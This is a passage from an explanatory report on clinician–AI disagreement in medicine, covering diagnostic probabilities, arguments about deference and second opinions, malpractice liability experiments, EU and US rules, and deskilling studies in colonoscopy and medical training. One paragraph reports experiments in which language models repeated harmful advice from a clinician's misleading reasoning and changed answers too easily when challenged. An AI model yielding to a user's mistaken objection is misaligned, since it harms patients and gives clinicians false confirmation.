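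Professional responsibility is another argument for clinician autonomy. Jensen and Bjerring write that, on the standard view in medical ethics, being autonomous partly means being someone others can ask for reasons and praise or blame. When IBM's Watson Oncology gave potentially dangerous treatment advice in a Danish pilot, the trial stopped. Nobody asked the software to justify its advice, though a doctor who made similar errors would almost certainly have had to explain them. If only people can answer for a diagnosis, the person who does so needs the evidence, time to examine it and the freedom to reject the AI's conclusion.

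This argument shows that responsibility and control belong together, but not that both have to stay with the clinician. A hospital or manufacturer could take responsibility for the cases that software closes. Bienefeld and colleagues recommend moving accountability away from clinicians if they can't interpret or control the AI. The radiologist with 120 drafts is in the worst position, because she is responsible for every report but has no time to judge them. Her hospital could give her time to read each image before she sees the draft, or accept responsibility for the drafts itself.

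## When clinician and AI disagree, and who answers for the result

A clinician who is free to reject an AI's conclusion has to decide when to do so. If she disagrees with the AI, she can follow it anyway, keep her own diagnosis or ask someone else. Any of these choices can harm the patient, and she may have to justify hers in court.

### How likely is the disease after a disagreement?

Suppose 20% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. An AI system and a clinician both have a specificity of 90%, but the AI's sensitivity is 90% and the clinician's is 80%. They judge 1,000 of these patients separately, and their errors are unrelated.

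| Who finds the disease | Diseased patients | Healthy patients | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 144 | 8 | 95% |
| Only the AI | 36 | 72 | 33% |
| Only the clinician | 16 | 72 | 18% |
| Neither | 4 | 648 | 0.6% |

If the AI finds the disease and the clinician doesn't, the chance that the patient has it is one in three. Odds give the same answer. They start at 1 to 4, the AI's positive result multiplies them by 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1), and the clinician's negative result multiplies them by 0.22 (0.2 ÷ 0.9):

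0.25 × 9 × 0.22 ≈ 0.5, or 1 to 2

The AI is more accurate than the clinician overall, but it is wrong in two-thirds of these disagreements because most of the patients are healthy. Following the AI would mean treating 72 healthy people, while following the clinician would leave 36 sick people untreated. If a missed case is twice as harmful as a needless treatment, the two policies do equal harm.

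Ordering another test may be better than relying on either the clinician's conclusion or the AI's. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, whose errors are unrelated to the earlier ones, would miss about two of the 36 sick patients and wrongly flag about four of the 72 healthy ones. The clinician should order such a test unless it is slow, risky or expensive.

In practice, the clinician and the AI will make some of the same errors. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors would raise the chance of disease in these disagreements only from 33% to 40%. But the number of sick patients whom both miss would rise from four to 16, and no disagreement would draw attention to them.

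### Defer or overrule?

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes three positions in the academic debate: deferring to the AI, letting the clinician overrule it, or asking a second human.

Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor who wants the best-supported belief should adopt the conclusion of a more accurate AI, although they worry that this conflicts with patient-centred care. Grote and Berens consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about a skin lesion with similar confidence. They think the dermatologist can reasonably defer, since the algorithm was probably trained on the opinions of several experts.

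As the table shows, however, an AI that is more accurate overall may still be wrong in a particular kind of disagreement. The clinician may also have evidence that the AI lacks, such as how ill the patient looks, and this objection applies however accurate the AI becomes. Pozzi and colleagues add that claims about AI's accuracy are often inflated. That objection is weaker now that AI alone has done better than most radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier.

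Official guidance, including that of the World Health Organization and the AMA, usually supports letting clinicians overrule AI. But Pozzi and colleagues point out that such guidance rarely specifies when clinicians should do so. A clinician might override a reliable system simply because she dislikes algorithms. To illustrate the danger, they cite a 2015 accident at the Alton Towers theme park in England, where staff overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system and the crash seriously injured five people. Pozzi and colleagues know of little research on patients harmed when clinicians wrongly overruled a medical AI.

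Clinicians can most easily justify overruling the AI when they can name something it didn't take into account, such as the earlier mammograms that readers consulted in the Scottish GEMINI study.

### Can an AI be a peer?

Kempt and Nagel (2022) argue for a second human opinion in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. They start from the philosophical idea of *peers*, people who have the same evidence and judge it about equally well. On the "equal weight" view, peers who disagree should each become less confident. Two doctors can then exchange reasons, and one may persuade the other, or they may agree that they need more evidence.

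Kempt and Nagel argue that an AI cannot be a peer in this sense because it can't take part in that exchange. Some methods show which features most influenced an algorithm's output, but the doctor has to interpret those features as medical reasons herself. The burden of proof shifts to her because she can't argue the AI out of its conclusion, and she can't simply ignore a second opinion meant to check her own.

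Some writers compare the AI to a colleague who gives a different diagnosis and then dies before the two doctors can discuss it. They argue that the first doctor should not simply adopt that diagnosis, however good the colleague's record was, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

Their solution is the *rule of disagreement*. The physician makes a diagnosis first. If the AI contradicts it, a second physician gives an opinion. If the AI agrees, nobody needs to do anything more.

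A blood test can change a doctor's mind without being a peer, but Kempt and Nagel argue that a second opinion is different because it is a complete rival diagnosis, not just another piece of evidence. Relying on the AI's accuracy would decide the disagreement in its favour without resolving it. This distinction matters more for explaining a decision to the patient than for estimating the chance of disease. In the worked example, the clinician could reach the one-in-three figure from the error rates alone, but reasons would help her work out whether this patient was an exception.

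Language models complicate the argument because they can give reasons and revise their answers when a doctor objects. But they may change their answers too easily. In the experiments by Lopez and colleagues described earlier, several models repeated harmful advice from a clinician's misleading reasoning. If a model changes its answer to match a doctor's after she objects, that is therefore weak evidence that she is right.

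### Why agreement needs checking too

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that Kempt and Nagel treat agreement as if it needed no justification. Two doctors can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. They can discover this by comparing their reasons, but a doctor can't compare reasons with an opaque AI. Jongsma and Sand conclude that if disagreement calls for a second physician, so does agreement. The AI would then save no time, which they consider a possible reason to reject the rule.

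In the worked example, sending patients to a second physician only when the clinician and the AI disagree would refer 196 of the 1,000 patients. Sending those on whom they agree as well would refer all 1,000. One of GEMINI's simulated arrangements was close to the disagreement-only rule. It reduced human readings by 44% and detected one fewer cancer, though interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, may yet reveal cases where the AI and the first reader were both wrong.

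Based on these numbers, it makes sense to treat agreement differently, but only if the clinician and the AI judge independently. When they separately find no disease, the patient's chance of having it is 0.6%, so a second physician would rarely find anything. If the clinician instead sees the AI's answer first and always copies it, the two never disagree, so the rule never brings in a second physician and nobody catches the 20 cases the AI misses. Pozzi and colleagues cite research by Rosenbacke and colleagues on this danger, which they call *false confirmation*, where the AI makes the same mistake as the clinician and leaves her more confident in it.

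Calling in a colleague only when a clinician and the AI disagree also gives the clinician a reason to agree. A tired doctor who changes her answer to match the AI's avoids both the extra work and the colleague's scrutiny. A clinic could reduce this temptation by recording her diagnosis before showing her the AI's, and by sending a random share of agreements to a second physician.

A second physician's opinion can greatly change the estimated chance of disease. Suppose the AI has found the disease, the first clinician hasn't, and an equally accurate colleague judges the case independently. The chance of disease rises from 33% to 80% if the colleague finds it and falls to 10% if she doesn't. The change would be smaller if the two clinicians tended to make the same mistakes. Pozzi and colleagues also warn that waiting for a colleague can be dangerous in an emergency, and that she may propose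 a third diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel themselves make an exception for places without enough doctors, where the need for care may outweigh the risk of misdiagnosis.

### Disagreements without a winner

Pozzi and colleagues reject the assumption that someone must always win a disagreement. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker prefers to monitor the patient without treatment, partly because the patient is stable and worried about bleeding.

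Dr Parker and the AI may disagree because she has spoken to the patient, while the AI may have relied mainly on the scan. They may also have the same evidence but weigh the earlier bleeding differently. Or the AI's recommendation may be meant to prevent another clot, while Dr Parker's is meant to avoid a serious bleed. After considering the AI's recommendation, she might choose a shorter course of blood thinners, which neither had proposed at first.

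Because disagreements have such varied causes, Pozzi and colleagues oppose a standard procedure for handling them. Their example suits this conclusion because it concerns treatment, where a compromise is often possible. In diagnosis, a patient either has a clot or doesn't, so the closest thing to a compromise is to leave the question open and collect more evidence. A breast-screening programme with thousands of disagreements needs a default procedure, if only so that similar women get similar care. The programme could still let readers depart from it when they record a reason.

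### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Disagreement also affects a clinician's legal position. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that in both the US and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. The test for a breach is what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances.

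A doctor who follows wrong advice from an AI is not automatically liable. A court would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the AI, for example whether she looked at the image herself and whether the patient belonged to a group the software was designed for. The patient might also have a claim against the hospital or the manufacturer.

A doctor who rejects an AI's correct advice isn't automatically liable, since careful doctors can disagree with a correct result. But the patient's lawyer can use the AI's output as evidence that the disease was detectable.

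The two risks are unequal. If a doctor follows a false alarm, the patient may have an unnecessary scan and never sue, but if the doctor rejects a correct alarm, the patient may die of an untreated disease. Doctors who want to avoid lawsuits therefore have a reason to act on every alarm. In the worked example, that would mean further tests or treatment for 72 healthy patients to find 36 sick ones. This may be sensible if the next step is a quick scan, but not if it is major surgery.

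### What mock jurors decided

Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers describe invented cases to members of the public and ask how they would judge them. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment with more than 1,300 people. In one scenario, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the patient sued. The radiologist's mistake was always the same, but the AI's part in the case varied:

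| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants saw how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist helped the radiologist only a little, while an AI that was right hurt the radiologist considerably. Participants were more sympathetic to the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rate. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people often assume AI gets everything right.

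The same team then tested whether the order of work matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants judged another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she had read it both before and after seeing the result.

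Participants may have valued the radiologist's extra effort in reading the scan twice, or that she had formed her own view before seeing the AI's. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, a workflow that protects her independence may also protect her in court. Reading every scan twice would take more time, but a department could limit second readings to scans where her first conclusion differs from the AI's.

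Grayson Baird, another member of the team, said in Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that radiologists are under pressure to go along with AI, because contradicting it can count against them if they turn out to be wrong. Patients then suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests. These experiments didn't measure how radiologists behave, though, and none of the scenarios above involved a radiologist who harmed a patient by following a false alarm.

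### When the AI departs from standard care

In 2019, the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen suggested that the law might discourage doctors from using AI for personalised care, since courts tend to favour doctors who follow standard practice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this prediction on 2,000 US adults. When the AI recommended standard care, participants thought doctors acted more reasonably if they accepted the advice than if they rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, accepting or rejecting the advice made no meaningful difference to how reasonable participants thought the doctors were.

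Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed by either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. They rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
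|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard care, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard care, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard care, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups gave the lowest rating to doctors who rejected standard advice, and so departed from both the AI's recommendation and normal practice. The German physicians rated doctors who accepted non-standard advice as highly as those who accepted standard advice, which suggests that AI advice can partly excuse a doctor for departing from normal care.

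The differences were small, and every average was above the middle of the scale. The study also covered one treatment decision, with data from 2023 and 2024, so it provides little evidence about missed diagnoses. Participants in these experiments read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so the results are better evidence of which facts influence people than of how often doctors would lose at trial.

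### Should the clinician be the one to answer?

The BMJ article *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that relying on clinicians to catch AI's errors shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the lump turns out to be cancer.

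Some consider it a fragile assumption that a busy clinician can care for patients and also reliably detect a complex system's errors. Much of the evidence on automation bias and ratification supports this view. AHRQ, the US health research agency, also warns that people who supervise a reliable system may become less vigilant and miss its rare errors. Doctors also can't inspect the training data or control software updates, yet according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, they remain legally exposed while manufacturers often disclaim liability.

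The main reply is that someone has to answer to the patient. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises a commentary by the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that deciding what to do next is different because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. A treatment that works in a trial may not suit someone with several illnesses, little support at home or different goals.

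Parsons and Rodman think doctors must keep three duties: considering the patient's circumstances, making hard choices with the patient, and taking responsibility for the outcome. They argue that a doctor who must answer for a decision weighs it differently from "a system with nothing to lose". But they also say her responsibility is real only if she still reasons about the decision. A clinician who approves a draft every minute doesn't meet that condition, so their argument supports giving her more time as much as keeping her responsible.

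The two positions are compatible if answering to a patient doesn't always mean paying for the harm. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) distinguishes legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. A doctor could explain a missed cancer to the patient and help put things right, while the manufacturer paid compensation for a fault the doctor couldn't have detected.

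*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes a similar division. Developers would be responsible for documenting the software's limits and validating updates, hospitals for local testing, training and monitoring, and clinicians for interpreting the output in the patient's context. Responsibility would still be hard to assign in some cases, such as when a doctor overlooks an obvious error after her hospital gave her too little time.

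Contracts can override how liability is divided. An indemnification clause makes one party cover another's legal losses, so a hospital could end up paying for a vendor's mistake. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October 2026 liability framework targets these clauses and splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework is a proposal, not law, and the AMA has an interest in limiting doctors' share of liability because it represents them.

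### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classes most diagnostic AI as high-risk. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* explains how the Act divides the duties. Developers must make the system accurate and robust, and design it so that people can oversee it. Hospitals must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act does not regulate clinicians directly, but hospitals will often assign them this oversight.

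Under Article 14, the person overseeing the system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The article doesn't specify when to do so or set a minimum time for each case. It also doesn't require a clinician to approve every diagnosis, so a hospital could use software that closes normal cases as long as people can monitor and stop it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that lists four conditions for effective oversight: time to assess the output, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene.

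These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Meanwhile, diagnostic software still has to meet the EU's medical device rules.

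The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient injured by defective software can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but generally still has to show that the software was defective and caused the injury. The directive covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026.

### US rules on decision support and review

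US federal law imposes no general duty on clinicians to approve an AI's diagnosis. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the FDA's rules for medical devices. According to FDA guidance revised in January 2026, exempt software must not analyse medical images and must support a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that reads X-rays therefore remains a medical device, while a program that suggests diagnoses from a patient's notes may be exempt.

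The exemption treats a professional's ability to check a recommendation as an adequate safeguard, an assumption that Toro-Tobon and colleagues call fragile. The 2026 revision also relaxed the FDA's approach to software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate. A single recommendation does less to prompt a clinician to consider alternatives.

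States regulate medical practice, and some have added rules on AI:

- **Texas** lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they act within their licence, review all records created with it and tell patients about its use. The law, Senate Bill 1188, took effect in September 2025.
- **Illinois** has barred AI from making independent decisions in psychotherapy since August 2025. A licensed professional must approve any treatment plan that it generates.
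- **California** has required health facilities since January 2025 to label messages about a patient's health that generative AI has written. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt.

California's exemption gives facilities a reason to have a clinician review messages, but also to record a quick glance as a review. The Utah pilots described earlier, by contrast, can eventually drop a physician's prior review.

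State medical boards can also discipline doctors. In a 2024 policy, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents them, calls the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm (quoted in Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*). The federation acknowledges that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still expects them to justify the decisions they base on it.

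## Whether clinicians keep the skill to judge for themselves

A doctor can take responsibility for a diagnosis based on an AI's advice only if she would have recognised bad advice. That takes skill, which using the AI may weaken. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried that they would lose their skills by relying too much on AI.

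### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing three terms for the ways AI could harm a clinician's own ability:

- *Deskilling* means losing a skill she once had.
- *Never-skilling* means failing to acquire a skill because the AI does the thinking through which she would have learned it.
- *Mis-skilling* means learning wrong habits from the AI's errors.

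Deskilling comes from lack of practice. A radiologist who edits AI drafts for ten years rarely has to search an image without a suggested answer. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that each decision to let the AI do the work may be reasonable, but that clinicians gradually lose the skill as these decisions add up.

Never-skilling can happen when trainees see the AI's answer before they have reasoned about the case. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that trainees need to struggle with difficult cases, make mistakes and discover why they were wrong. They also need to see thousands of normal images. Mis-skilling could occur if an AI kept labelling a harmless pattern as cancer and a trainee learned to do the same.

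*AI as Teammate* says deskilling should be easier to detect and reverse than never learning a skill or learning the AI's mistakes, because a clinician's earlier results provide a comparison and her employer can restore the missing practice. A trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier results. If a trainee has learned the AI's mistakes, she will agree with the AI, so comparing her answers with its output won't reveal those mistakes.

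### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most direct evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software provides concurrent support by marking suspected growths on the live video. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

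Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, while doctors got used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

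Without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of detection were 31% lower.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. Doctors who wait for the AI to mark something instead of searching may carry that habit over to colonoscopies without AI. A change in attention would also explain how performance could drop within three months after decades of practice, since the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

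But Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Doctors may have been more hurried, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear from the article whether the centres had randomly assigned all the later patients examined without AI.

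The results on AI days also suggest that the patients had changed. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Either their skills had declined so much that AI could not make up the loss, or there were fewer adenomas to find. Chance may also have exaggerated the drop. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as often happens after an unusually good period.

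*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the study's other outcomes, which did not significantly worsen. But these outcomes are weak evidence against a loss of skill. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, almost the same proportional drop as in the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed the same, but these were so rare that the data are compatible with a fall of almost half.

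### Later studies of colonoscopy

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether any loss of skill lasts. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure tracks the adenoma detection rate but relies on doctors' own estimates of polyp size.

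| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenoma or cancer) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Experienced Norwegian doctors had 7% lower odds of finding a polyp after they stopped using AI than before they started, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may disappear once a doctor no longer switches between working with and without AI.

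The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but most of that gain did not last. After the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination, the odds of finding polyps were 3% higher in the last phase than in the first. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so this estimate is imprecise. Trainees might also have improved without AI over the average of 17 months between the two phases. The trial had no group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether AI held back their learning.

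*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared 4,712 colonoscopies in rooms with and without AI over three years at one Japanese centre. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of doctors at 53. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who had started with low rates did not change significantly. But ordinary improvement over three years could hide a modest loss of skill.

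The evidence for lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore weak, and even a temporary drop in skill depends on the Polish study for support. Using automation for longer may erode skill more. Lenharo describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and, when it was taken away, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Trainees who learn with AI

Never-skilling is harder to study because researchers need a comparable group that learned without AI. According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, Ke and colleagues acknowledged in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 that there is no direct evidence from medical training.

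The closest experiments come from other fields. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in mathematics practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A more guided AI tutor avoided much of this harm. However, *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) found that the drop in exam scores was less certain under a stricter statistical analysis.

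In a trial by the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Lenharo reports that those with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code. A clinician who reviews an AI's diagnoses needs a similar ability to find errors.

Mis-skilling has been easier to demonstrate in medical trainees. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025), one group classified tissue samples with an AI that was consistently wrong about certain cases, while a control group had no help. Both groups then classified new samples unaided. The group trained with AI made more errors on the kind of case the AI had got wrong and, according to Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, was slightly more accurate on the kind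 it had got right. The trainees seem to have learned from both its correct and incorrect answers. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) had earlier tested whether people pick up an AI's errors in three simulated diagnostic experiments.

AI explanations may not help novices much even when they are correct. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones didn't significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a longer study by Xin and colleagues of 372 senior medical students who used AI under supervision for 12 months. It measured their critical thinking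 with self-reported surveys, so it can't show how well they would diagnose alone.

### AI as a teacher

AI can also improve skills that people later use without it. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised study of 12 radiology residents who were learning to classify breast ultrasound images. After training, the average score was 52 for those taught with AI, 54 for those taught face to face by an expert, and 38 for those who studied alone. The groups were tiny, but AI teaching could help the many hospitals that have too few experts to teach every trainee in person.

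In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot while an AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They still did better than a control group when tested without the guidance. Stitching is a manual skill, however, and tracing an expert's movements is closer to doing the task than reading a finished diagnosis is to making one.

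Wu suggests using AI in a way that would leave the reasoning to the trainee. It could go through thousands of cases the trainee has already interpreted, find patterns in her mistakes and create exercises to correct them. No human supervisor sees enough of a trainee's work to do that.

### Skills medicine could afford to lose

Medicine has given up skills before. Wu notes that CT and MRI made some skills for reading conventional X-rays less important. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Chehade says that 15 to 20 years later, they can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

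Some loss of unaided skill may be acceptable if AI is nearly always available. In a hypothetical example, doctors find adenomas in 28% of examinations before they have AI, in 34% with it, and in 22% when it later becomes unavailable. Patients as a group benefit if AI is used in more than half of examinations, and the overall detection rate reaches 33.4% if it is used in 95%.

Evidence from the United States suggests that AI can improve the results of colonoscopy. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports higher detection with AI in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies. HMP Global Learning Network describes another study in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between six and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. Other improvements over the same years could explain part of that difference. In Poland,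 by contrast, detection was below its earlier level even when AI was used. If AI caused that fall, using it more often would not have made up for it.

In the surgical example, surgeons could stop opening the abdomen because they became able to treat complications of the new methods with those same methods. Clinicians can likewise do without a diagnostic skill only if nobody relies on them to catch the AI's mistakes or take over when it fails.

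### Why the arrangement matters

Ratification relies on clinicians to catch the AI's mistakes, yet gives them little practice at diagnosing without a draft. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that trainees who learn ultrasound only with AI may never be able to tell when it is wrong. A hospital that tests ratification today is mostly testing clinicians who learned before AI. As they retire, their successors may correct a smaller share of the AI's errors, even if the software and the rules stay the same.

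Rule-out doesn't need a clinician's skill for the cases it closes, but it gives trainees less practice with normal images. *Deskilling dilemma* argues that seeing fewer common cases early in training prevents clinicians from developing pattern recognition. The normal images that remain are also unusual, because the AI rated all of them at least slightly suspicious. A trainee who saw only these could get a distorted idea of normal anatomy. Having trainees report some of the closed cases, as Nash and colleagues suggest, would reduce this problem.

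Clinicians get the most practice when the AI gives a second opinion, provided they diagnose every case before seeing its answer. If cases are divided between the AI and clinicians, clinicians keep their skill only for the kinds of case they still receive. A software update that sent them different cases could then leave them making diagnoses they haven't made for years.

### Do the remedies work?

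"There is no established solution against deskilling right now," Mori told Lenharo. Most proposals rest on theories of learning or on studies of related problems.

Wu recommends that trainees interpret an image before seeing the AI's assessment. In colonoscopy, this would require a doctor to inspect the bowel twice. Interpreting first guarantees some practice, but trainees also need to find out whether they or the AI was right. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Cabitza and Vicente in which people's later accuracy without AI depended on how the AI had supported them, particularly on whether they got feedback after each case. The difference may not reflect better judgement, though, because some participants may have become more likely to give one particular answer.

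Regular sessions without AI are another common proposal. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter responding to the Polish study of the same title, recommends such sessions in routine work or simulation. But the Polish doctors already performed 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI, and detection fell in those examinations. If AI caused the fall, doing almost half of them without it was not enough to prevent it. Sessions with feedback on missed adenomas might work better, and simulation would avoid withholding AI from patients who could benefit.

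The letter also recommends separately auditing performance with and without AI. This is practical for a large department but not for one doctor. An auditor would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from before the change and 800 from after it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. The Polish doctors averaged 76 each over the whole study.

A hospital could get results sooner by seeding a clinician's normal work with stored cases whose answers are known. If 0.8% of screened women have cancer, a radiologist has to read about 12,500 mammograms to see 100 cancers, whereas the hospital could seed 100 over a year. It could also attach a wrong AI result to some of them, as researchers did in the mammogram experiment and the Pakistani trial described earlier. Those experiments show that planted errors can reveal over-reliance, but not that seeded cases preserve skill.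 The hospital would have to remove the seeded cases before they affected a real patient's record, and tell clinicians afterwards what they had missed.

Ke and colleagues propose that students first build competence without AI, then learn how far to trust it, and only then use it under supervision. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and recommendation for AI engagement), a method for the supervisors. The mathematics trial gives some support to limiting what AI does for learners, but it didn't test whether they should start without AI. Medical schools could find out by randomly assigning students to start using AI in different years, then testing all of them without it.
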